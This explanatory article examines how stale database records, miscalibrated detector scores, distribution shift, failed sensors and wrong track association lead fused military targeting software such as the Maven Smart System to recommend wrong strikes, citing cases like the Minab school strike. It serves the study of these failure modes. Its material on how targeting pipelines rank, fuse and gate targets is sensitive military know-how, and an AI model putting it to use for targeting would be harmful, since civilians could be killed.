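# How faulty and outdated data lead AI targeting systems to recommend wrong strikes

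## From sensor data to a strike recommendation

A fused targeting system is software that combines sensor data and records in one interface and helps military staff propose, rank and plan strikes. It produces strike recommendations, each of which gives a proposed target's location and stated identity, and often a priority or a weapon. A human then decides whether to act on the recommendation. The US military's fused targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds.

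Faulty data in such a system can kill people nobody meant to attack. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told the newspaper that the site was still under an old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but how much the software contributed is in dispute.

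Fusion means combining data from several sensors or records into one estimate of what is where. If two sources have the same fault, the combined estimate is no better than either of them, though it may look much more certain. *Design of a Framework to Facilitate Decisions Using Information Fusion* (Abo Neama, Ismail and colleagues, 2013) defines fusion as producing a better result than any single source could provide, which assumes that the combination succeeds.

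### What the sources supply

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. They include satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and signals intelligence (Military Times), as well as intelligence reports and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The table groups the main inputs into five kinds. Its intervals are typical of each kind of source and do not describe Maven's own feeds.

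| Source | What it supplies | How often | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | A still picture from above, often sharp enough to count vehicles | From several times a day to once in many days, depending on orbits, cloud and competing requests | Anything under cloud or a roof; events between two passes |
| Drone video | Moving pictures of a small area | Many frames a second while the aircraft stays overhead | Anything outside the frame or indoors |
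| Radar | Positions and speeds of moving objects, or still images, through cloud and darkness | Seconds to minutes apart from an aircraft; hours to days from a satellite | Colour and markings; in moving-target mode, a vehicle that has stopped |
| Intercepted signals | The type and rough location of a transmitter, sometimes the content | Only when somebody transmits | A silent object; which of several nearby vehicles carries the radio |
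| Database record | A site's name, function, coordinates and history | Whenever an analyst edits it, perhaps years apart | Any change since the last check |

One source often fills gaps left by another. Radar works through cloud that blocks a camera's view, and a drone can follow a truck between satellite passes. A building's purpose is harder to determine. An image may contain clues, such as a playground or a row of launchers, but until someone notices them and writes them down, staff rely on the existing record.

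An entry's record age is the time since anyone last checked its facts against the world. This is easy to confuse with the time since the last edit, which can be much shorter. If an analyst corrects the spelling of a site's name today, the entry gets a new date but its record age doesn't change. To tell the two apart, a later user needs the entry's provenance, a history of where each piece of data came from, when it was collected and what it was derived from.

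### One truck, eight steps

In a hypothetical case, a truck with a long covered load leaves a depot at nine in the morning and drives west. It may be a missile launcher or a water tanker.

Detection is the first step in processing a drone's footage of the road. A detector, a machine-learning model that marks objects in images, processes each frame and outputs a box around the truck, a label such as "launcher", and a confidence score such as 0.71. Later steps often use only this output, so details it omits, such as a hose on the back of the truck, don't affect them.

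The box so far marks only a position in the image. Registration aligns the sensors to a common position, direction and clock. It converts pixel positions and radar bearings into map coordinates with a common time, so that the sensors' reports can be compared. To place the drone's detection on the map, the software needs the aircraft's position, the angle of its camera and the height of the ground. At a distance of 5 km, a pointing error of a tenth of a degree shifts the truck's calculated position about 9 m sideways. If the truck is travelling at 15 m per second, a clock error of two seconds shifts that position 30 m along the road.

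By now a radar has reported a moving object nearby and a listening post has picked up a radio. The next step, association, matches the reports, tracks and records that refer to the same object. A track is the system's running record of one object, built from successive sensor reports. A common method predicts each tracked object's current position, measures the distance from there to a new registered report, and divides that distance by the combined uncertainty of the prediction and the report. If the radar's object lies 40 m from the predicted position and the combined standard deviation is 25 m, the ratio is 1.6, and most systems would accept the match.

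Fusion in the narrow sense comes next. The paired reports go in, and one estimate with one uncertainty comes out, which updates the track. For independent measurements x₁, x₂ and so on, with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the standard method weights each measurement by 1/σ²:

fused position = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), with variance 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

Suppose the drone measures the truck's east–west position with a standard deviation of 10 m and the radar with one of 20 m. The fused position then has a standard deviation of about 8.9 m, better than either sensor alone. The radio intercept, accurate to perhaps 500 m, adds almost nothing to the position but is useful in the next step.

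The software identifies the truck by combining the track, the detector's label, the type of radio and any records about the place the truck came from. In a simple example that ignores the radio, the odds between launcher and tanker start even. If the detector produces this label three times as often for launchers as for tankers, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The software then adds the depot's database entry, which reads "missile battalion". If trucks from such a depot are five times as likely to be launchers, the odds become 15 to 1, or 94%. The software would calculate the same 94% if the battalion had moved away in 2019 and the entry had not been updated.

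The software then uses the identified tracks, the commander's priorities and the available weapons to produce a ranked list of strike recommendations. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), commanders in that war could generate lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the entries by strategic importance with the help of a language model.

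Human reviewers examine the target file, which holds the collected evidence, identity, coordinates and approvals for one proposed target. In vetting, they check the intelligence behind the target, and in validation, they check that striking it is lawful and serves the commander's aims. They then approve the target, refuse it or ask for another look.

The last step is the strike, which takes coordinates, a time and a weapon as inputs. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not use the target's identity, so it hits that point whatever is there. Damage reports then return to the system as new data, and Klare writes that Maven can produce new target lists from them in minutes. An error in a damage report can therefore start another round of targeting.

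### The JDL levels

Engineers have standard names for much of the process that turns sensor data into a strike recommendation. In the 1980s, a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body, divided data fusion into levels, which later authors revised.

Level 0 covers work on raw signals and pixels, including most of detection. Level 1, object assessment, covers registration, association, position fusion and identification, which make up most of the processing in the truck example. Level 2, situation assessment, covers relations between objects, such as the truck belonging to a convoy and the convoy to a battalion. At Level 3, impact assessment (threat assessment in the older version), the system estimates what the battalion could do and what would follow from acting against it, and the ranking draws on these estimates. Level 4, process refinement,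 covers managing the sensors, such as sending the drone back for another pass. Some authors add a Level 5 for the human user, which would include review, but the model does not cover the strike itself.

The numbers identify functions, not the order in which the system performs them. A Level 2 conclusion can feed back into a lower level, as when software settles a doubtful label as "launcher" because the vehicles alongside are labelled launchers. This helps if the neighbouring labels are right, but otherwise one wrong label spreads through the convoy. Abo Neama and colleagues use a coarser division into sensor-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion, and they count the information shown to an operator as part of the decision level.

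### Planned targets and newly found ones

The truck is a target found during operations. US doctrine calls the handling of such targets dynamic targeting, as distinct from deliberate targeting, which deals with planned targets from lists that analysts build over years. A planned target is usually a fixed site, and it goes through the steps in a different order. It starts as a database record that already has an identity and coordinates, and it may never pass through a detector. Sensors can confirm the record later if someone orders a new image and compares the two.

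The likely errors therefore differ between the two kinds of target. For a newly found target, the evidence is recent but thin, and the main risks are a wrong label, a wrong match or a hurried reading of what a vehicle is doing. In the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed 10 civilians, people rather than a detector made this kind of error. Analysts watched a car for hours and mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. For a planned target, such as the Minab school site, the evidence is plentiful but may be old. Several offices may have handled the file, but their agreement is weak confirmation if they all took the site's function from the same entry.

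Speed blurs the distinction between planned and newly found targets. In past conflicts, staffs spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, work that includes checking how each target serves the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staffs used Maven to condense much of this work into several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times. A planned target can then have an old record and also receive only a short review, a weakness that used to be particular to newly found targets.

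### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a small Pentagon team with the narrow job of applying machine learning to drone footage so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Google, an early contractor, let its contract lapse after its staff protested, and Palantir took over. Around 2022 the Pentagon began splitting the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery, and its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), as DefenseScoop reported in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

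The Maven Smart System grew out of this as the common interface. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for it with Palantir in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Terrill says the government owns the platform and Palantir developed it, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, introduced it in March 2026 as Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes his demonstration. With a few clicks, a user turns an object on the map into a detection and moves it into a workflow. The software proposes courses of action and helps find the best asset for the strike, and the user picks one and passes it on for execution. Stanley stressed that all of this happens in one system, whereas decision-makers used to consult eight or nine.

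Using eight separate systems was slow, but an analyst who moved between them had a chance to notice when two disagreed. Merging the feeds removes that accidental check, and someone must decide in advance whether and how the software will show disagreements. In a 2024 version of the map, yellow outlines marked potential targets and blue ones marked friendly forces or no-strike zones. A school would have appeared in blue only if someone had put it on the no-strike list.

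Use of Maven has grown quickly. By March 2026 every US combatant command was working with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). At the same event, Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software proposed and how many it only helped to process.

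NGA Maven, the imagery agency's share of Project Maven, became a program of record in November 2023, as Defense Daily reported in *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg did not order the same change for the Maven Smart System until March 9, 2026, with a deadline of the end of September. His memo also moved the system's administration and oversight from the NGA to a program office inside the CDAO, and its contracts to the Army. Army Colonel Molly Solsbury now directs the program, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

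It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. On September 22, eight days before it, Harper said the transition still had to be completed. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports the department's assurance that the renaming does not change the status of existing programs, but this does not establish whether the deadline was met. Experts want the office to publish more about itself, as the CDAO used to do, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

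On paper, humans still make the decision to strike. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and the doubt is warranted because the Pentagon discloses little about how long a review takes or what a reviewer sees. The Los Angeles Times places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review, in a process that has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the newspaper that the government is chiefly responsible for the quality of the data it feeds into the system. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform that proposes targets for human review is very different from one on which commanders run the targeting itself, and thought that program-of-record status could in theory move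 Maven towards the second role.

Other militaries have similar systems. *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026), a Vanguard USA article that relays other outlets, reports that NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 and declared it fully technically capable in June 2026. It also reports that Germany and France have so far declined it for their own forces and that France has developed a service called Arcadia. Poland has signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million, according to The Insider's *Польша купит у Palantir ИИ-систему для анализа данных с поля боя*, which cites Bloomberg. Ukraine's Delta merges battlefield reports on a shared map. The magazine +972 has described two Israeli systems, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people.

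### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The case for fusion rests on a sound piece of statistics. Suppose that the truck has parked and the drone measures its position n times. Each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ, independent of the others, and a misaligned camera also shifts every reading by the same distance b. The average of the readings then has an expected squared error of

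b² + σ²/n

More readings shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first. If σ is 10 m and b is 30 m, the typical error (the square root of that sum) is 31.6 m for one reading and 30.0 m for a hundred. If the software has no information about the misalignment, it calculates the uncertainty of its estimate as σ/√n, which falls from 10 m to 1 m even though the estimate is typically less than two metres closer to the truck.

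Sensor noise and the occasional blurred frame contribute to random error (σ), which fusion handles well. A shared clock fault or an inaccurate terrain model used by every sensor's software contributes to shared bias (b). Adding a different kind of sensor helps reduce this bias only if the new sensor does not have the same fault.

An outdated record is even harder to correct, because there may be nothing to average it against. A hundred sharp images of the depot can locate its roof to within a metre, but the database will still list it as a "missile battalion", so the fused entry will combine an accurate location with a false identity. Repetition can also strengthen the error. An intelligence report might call the depot a missile site because its writer relied on the same database entry. If the software treats the report as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by five a second time,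 and the odds that the truck is a launcher rise from 15 to 1 to 75 to 1. The stated probability is then almost 99%, although nobody has checked what the depot is used for.

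## Wrong labels on detected objects

The truck's identification was based partly on the depot's record and partly on the detector's label, "launcher", which had a score of 0.71. Like the record, the label can be wrong, and its score often doesn't reliably indicate how likely an error is.

### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A truck 12 m long spans 24 pixels if each pixel covers half a metre of ground, but only six if each covers two metres, and at that size a launcher and a tanker may look the same. The detector is usually a neural network, which puts these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. Early layers respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers respond to combinations of these common in pictures of trucks or roofs. For each candidate box, the last layer produces a raw score for every label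 on a fixed list.

Developers train the network on images in which people have already drawn and labelled boxes around objects. An algorithm adjusts the network's multipliers step by step so that the correct labels score higher. Training one algorithm for Project Maven might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

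Many detectors convert the raw scores z into shares that add up to one, with a formula called the softmax:

confidence in label i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the list contains only launcher, tanker and bus, and the truck's raw scores are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.2. The shares are then 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. If the largest share exceeds a threshold somebody has chosen, the software draws a box marked "launcher, 0.71"; otherwise it draws nothing.

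These shares look like probabilities, but the formula would produce them from any three numbers. If the truck is a mobile crane, which isn't on the list, the shares still add up to 1, and one of the three wrong labels gets the largest share. Early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 it marked trees as people and rocks as buildings. Developers can make such errors rarer by adding a "background" label or scoring each label separately, but the network also has to learn from examples what counts as background.

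The size of the raw scores is also partly arbitrary. Doubling all three raises the launcher's share from 0.71 to 0.88 without any new evidence about the truck. Training tends to inflate scores in this way because, once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, the algorithm can still improve the training result by pushing the correct labels' shares closer to one. The scores can therefore keep rising after the labels stop improving.

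In video, the threshold can also make the marking on an object flicker. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed every frame separately, so the marking disappeared whenever the detector missed the object in a frame. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The shape of the marking also mattered, because a solid blob could hide what a person was carrying on his shoulder, while a box would leave it visible.

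### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes with a score of 0.7, 70% should have the correct label:

P(label correct | score = s) = s, for every s

To measure this, testers take boxes whose true labels they know, sort them into bands by score, and compare each band's average score with its share of correct labels. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of boxes in each band. Suppose 600 boxes have an average score of 0.9 and 80% of their labels are correct, while 400 boxes have an average score of 0.6 and 55% of their labels are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

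Poor calibration causes errors in a fused system because later steps use the detector's score as a measure of how strong the evidence is. A score of 0.9 enters the calculation as odds of 9 to 1. If labels with that score are right only half the time, the true odds are 1 to 1, and the odds used in every later step start out nine times too high. Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful, though. If a quarter of the vehicles on a road are launchers, a detector that gives every vehicle a launcher score of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

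### Fifty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

A detector's detection rate, or recall, is the share of launchers that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it flags. An analyst looking at an alarm instead needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are right.

Suppose that a region contains 10,000 vehicles and 50 of them are launchers. The detector flags 90% of the launchers, which makes 45 true alarms. It also flags 2% of the other 9,950 vehicles, which makes 199 false ones. Of the 244 alarms, about 18% are right. In general, if π is the share of launchers among all vehicles, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

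precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The detector in this example classified 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98%. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.5%.

Precision also depends heavily on the mix of vehicles in the test. On a test set of 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, the same detector would produce 4,500 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 98%. The mix also affects how reliable a confidence score is. If a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on this balanced set, the odds that a vehicle with that score is a launcher are 9 to 1. In the region, other vehicles outnumber launchers by 199 to 1, so the odds fall to 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%.

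Raising the threshold increases precision but causes the detector to miss more launchers. If a stricter setting cut the false alarm rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 60%, the analyst would get 30 true alarms and 20 false ones. Precision would rise to 60%, but the detector would miss 20 launchers instead of 5. To reach a precision of 90% without missing more launchers, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.05%, a fortieth of its original value. A second sensor can also raise precision, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the detector's.

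Police license plate cameras also produce wrong labels. Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) reports on 1,427 alerts that Flock Safety cameras sent to a Californian police department in 2023 and 2024, each for a vehicle supposedly stolen or tied to a felony. In 71% of them, the software had misread the plate. Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. Both figures can be true, because at 96% per character, with independent errors, the software would read a seven-character plate entirely correctly only 75% of the time. Most passing cars are also not wanted, so misread plates that happen to match a wanted one can outnumber the wanted cars. Flock blames the city's older cameras, which were mounted higher and farther away than it recommends, and these probably made the result worse. One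 man's car set off at least six false alerts because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8, so repeated readings did not correct the error.

The public evidence on Maven's false alarms is thin. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, says that Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a 20 km by 20 km area would contain 4,000. This indicates how much sorting the software left to people, but precision cannot be calculated without the number of correct detections.

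During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. The system did not use machine learning to identify targets. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Royal Air Force inquiry attributed the accident to several factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles in that war, so even a low misclassification rate would be expected to turn some friendly aircraft into targets.

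### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. The mix of objects may change, as it did between the balanced test set and the region with 50 launchers. Staff can correct for this with arithmetic if they know the new mix. The objects themselves may also look different because of new terrain, a new sensor or a new model of launcher. Developers then need new examples, because no formula can correct for the change in appearance.

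In an experiment made public in December 2021, an Air Force target recognition program performed poorly when its targets' appearance changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, listed in the news digest of Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), relays remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the Air Force staff. The experimental program first received slanting views from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

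The program's confidence implied odds of 9 to 1 that it was right, but its actual record was 1 to 3, so a fusion step that used the score uncorrected would have overstated the odds by a factor of 27. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can fail without its confidence falling, but weak evidence for anything more precise, because Simpson was speaking from memory or notes, gave no number of images, and described a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with different sensor data.

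Project Maven's developers met the same problem in the field. *Point, click, destroy* reports that algorithms with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson put the Philippines figure at 30% or lower in an interview with The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The team then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, after which the scores began to recover. Manson stressed that this took time, which a military may not have in the first days of a war. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

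The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg article of late February 2024, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The article put Maven's rate of correct identification at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Military Times repeated the numbers in the present tense in 2026 and attributed them to Pentagon data, but gave no sample size or list of objects. "Correctly identify" might mean the share of real objects that the software found, or the share of its labels that were right. If it means the share found, the figures don't measure false alarms.

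Comparing the software with humans is also harder than it looks. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also argued that software and analysts did different jobs, since software could search areas too large for any analyst and pass what it found to a human for checking. The software could also be much faster. *Point, click, destroy* reports that an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view shortly before a planned drone strike, and that Maven later detected him in the same footage in less than a second.

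No comparable overall figure for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The closest is Manson's account of an effort that began in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships and train detectors on them. Officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". Nearly all the public figures on Maven's accuracy, from Somalia to the Chinese ships, come from Manson's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kraus notes that readers might wonder whether Manson's military sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

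### Labels, weather, angle and disguise

Some errors begin with the people who label the training images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures when they got fed up. Commercial firms later did the labelling, with mixed results. Manson told The Wire China that problems persist, although the NGA has a $700 million contract just for labelling.

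Wrong labels also distort test results. Suppose a detector choosing between launcher and tanker is right 95% of the time, and the labels in the test set are right 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, detector and label agree in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases, and the detector looks worse than it is. If the errors are shared, the detector looks better than it is. Labellers who call every long covered load a launcher will do so in both the training set and the test set. The detector then learns the same mistake, and the test counts it as correct.

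Weather and dirt remove information from the image before the detector receives it. Snow hides outlines and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. At sea, spray on the lens sometimes stopped an algorithm from following a ship, Manson said, and a drone boat with only one camera is more vulnerable to this than a boat with several.

The viewing angle determines which features of a vehicle are visible. From the side, a launcher may be recognisable by its wheels and the outline of its tubes. From directly above, neither is visible, and the launcher looks like a long rectangle, much like a tanker. A training set can contain a million oblique images and still not show the network what a launcher looks like from above. Defense One points out that it is easy to get more pictures of pedestrians and street lights from any angle, but not of Chinese or Russian missile launchers. Developers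 therefore also use synthetic images generated from real ones. These can fill in missing angles, but if the generator gets a vehicle's shape wrong, the detector will learn the wrong shape.

Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He considered the technology effective in massive offensives, where the targets are in the open. His experience doesn't apply directly to detectors on satellites or large drones, but it suggests that a detector's performance on exposed vehicles is a poor predictor of its performance on hidden ones.

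Decoys cause false alarms by imitating the features that an observer or detector relies on, such as shape, heat or radio emissions. They need not be convincing in any other respect. They also lower precision, because real vehicles make up a smaller share of the objects that look like them. Using different kinds of sensors makes the deception harder, since a decoy that looks right in a photograph may have the wrong temperature or radar reflection.

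A system can also label an object's type correctly but get its condition wrong. At Fort Liberty in North Carolina in 2020, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was a suitable target on an army base, but in a war, labeling a disabled tank simply as a tank would lead soldiers to waste a rocket or miss that an earlier strike had succeeded. In Ukraine, the algorithms couldn't distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage.

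### When one sensor fails

Combining sensors should protect against some of these problems, but this depends on how the software combines them. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested seven systems that combine a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The systems came from research on self-driving cars and were built to detect cars, track objects or estimate the distance to every point in a picture. The study added simulated faults to a standard set of driving data and divided each system's performance with a fault by its performance without it. A result of 1 means no loss and 0 means complete failure.

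The average result across the seven systems and three severity levels was 0.96 for excess brightness, 0.83 for darkness, 0.72 for rain and 0.29 for fog. Fog degrades both sensors together, so neither can compensate for the other. Small alignment errors also greatly reduced performance. Most of the systems failed completely when the lidar was rotated two degrees about one of its axes. A lidar delay of 0.3 seconds cut the results of the two tracking systems to about 0.4, while the same delay in the camera reduced them by only 10% to 20%.

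The researchers then removed one sensor's data. Without lidar, all seven systems scored zero, even though the camera still worked. Without the camera, three scored zero and the other four scored between 0.13 and 0.58. One system did better with no camera image than with an image missing half or three quarters of its pixels. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining pixels may have interfered with the lidar data. If so, a damaged feed can be worse than no feed, and software that only checks whether a feed is arriving would miss the more harmful fault.

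They also tried repairs. In one system that combines the two sensors' finished detections, they added a path that let confident lidar-only detections reach the output. This raised the system's result without a camera from zero to 0.94 but did not help when the lidar was lost. The tests used simulated faults and covered only cars on roads, and the numbers cannot be applied to Maven, whose internal design is not public. But the finding that two sensors do not automatically back each other up does carry over, so developers have to design the backup and test it by switching each sensor off.

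*Event Driven Sensor Fusion* (Roheda, Krim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general repair. Using data recorded while all sensors work, the system learns a transformation for each sensor that maps its readings into a common representation. If a sensor later breaks, the system uses the other sensors' readings in that representation. The paper pairs radar with a telescope to detect space debris, and ground vibration with sound to detect people and vehicles. It reports better performance than ignoring the damaged sensor. However, the method can recover only information that the sensors share. If the lost camera was the only sensor that could have shown a hose on the back of the truck, the system cannot recover that detail from the radar data.

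### Checks on the label

Recalibration is the simplest check on a detector's scores. A common version is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all raw scores by a number T, chosen so that the scores fit a set of labelled images left out of training. With T = 2, the truck's raw scores become 1.0, 0.5 and −0.6, and the launcher's share falls from 0.71 to 0.55. The order of the labels doesn't change, so recalibration never corrects a wrong label. Recalibrated scores are about right on average for data like the held-out images, but a score of 0.8 could still mean that the label is right 95% of the time in the desert and 65% of the time in snow. Recalibration also stops being reliable under distribution shift, when new images differ from the held-out ones. The Air Force program could have been perfectly recalibrated on oblique images and still have given 90% confidence scores on images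 taken from above.

Software can also test whether an input is unfamiliar. One method uses the numbers in the network's inner layers to measure how far a new image lies from the training images, and raises a warning beyond a set distance. If developers set that distance so that 99% of familiar images fall within it, they can expect false warnings on about 1% of familiar images as long as conditions stay the same. They can't make a similar estimate of how many unfamiliar images the test will catch, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. The test has a good chance of flagging a snow-covered landscape if the network was trained on desert images, but a poor chance of flagging a decoy, because decoys are built to resemble familiar objects.

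Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Developers take n labelled images left out of training and, for each image, subtract the share that the detector gave the true label from 1, so a higher value means a worse prediction. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 images, that is the 90th value. If it equals 0.78, the set for a new object includes every label whose share is at least 0.22. The detector gave the truck shares of 0.71 for launcher, 0.26 for tanker and 0.03 for a third label, so the set is "launcher or tanker". That result gives a reviewer a reason to ask for another look, which "launcher, 0.71" might not have done.

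The guarantee holds for any detector, however badly calibrated and whatever the shape of its errors. But it requires the new object and the held-out images to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A new sensor or climate breaks this condition. Video can also break it, because a thousand frames of one truck are far closer to one example than to a thousand.

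The guarantee is also an average over all objects. Among the 10,000 vehicles, the sets could leave out the true label for all 50 launchers and still contain it for 99.5% of vehicles. Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately for each label, but they then need at least 19 held-out examples of a launcher for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. Separate calibration still doesn't solve the rare-object problem, because the probability that a set contains the true label is not the probability that a vehicle marked "launcher" is one. If the sets include the true label for 98% of the 9,950 other vehicles, they may still leave it out for 199 of them, as many as the false alarms in the original example.

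The last option is to let the model abstain, returning no label when its score is too low or its conformal set is too large. Developers can use held-out data to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among the remaining labels below a chosen limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence. This guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, and abstention fails worst when the detector gives wrong labels high scores. If the 90% in the Air Force experiment was the average score, at least half of the outputs must have scored 80% or more, and a rule to abstain below 80% would have kept all of those.

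Abstention also gives analysts more work, which they may have little time for. If the detector withholds a label for 5% of the 10,000 vehicles, analysts have 500 more objects to look at, twice the number of alarms in the original example. The interface also has to show when the detector has withheld a label. If it draws no box, a reviewer can't tell an unidentified object from empty ground.

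## Reports matched to the wrong object

A correct label can end up on the wrong vehicle. Once the association software attaches a detector's label to a track, the label stays with that track even if later reports come from a different object. Suppose a detector correctly labels a truck as a launcher. If the software then adds a bus's reports to the truck's track, the screen shows the bus as a launcher, with the truck's history and possibly its place on the target list.

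### Predict, gate, choose

Whenever new reports arrive, the software first uses each tracked object's last known position and speed to predict where it is now. This prediction is uncertain because the earlier measurements contained errors and the driver may have braked or turned, and the uncertainty grows until the next report.

Next, the software draws a gate around the predicted position, which is the region in which a report may belong to the track. It measures how far each report z lies from the predicted report ẑ with the squared Mahalanobis distance, and admits the report if the result is no larger than a threshold γ:

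d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ) ≤ γ

The matrix S combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. It can stretch the gate in one direction, for example along a road, because a vehicle's position is harder to predict along the road than across it. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, d is the distance divided by the standard deviation. In the earlier truck example that ratio was 1.6, so d² was 2.56. *MOTLEE* (2023), a method for robots that track objects together, uses the same rule, so a measurement outside the gate cannot join the track.

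If the errors follow a normal distribution in two dimensions, the true report falls outside the gate with probability exp(−γ/2), so a threshold of γ = 9.21 gives a gate that includes the true report 99% of the time. With a position error of 50 m (one standard deviation in each direction), this gate is a circle with a radius of 152 m and an area of π × 9.21 × 50² m², or 0.072 km². On an empty plain, the truck would probably be the only vehicle inside. In a town with 40 vehicles per km², about 3 others would be inside.

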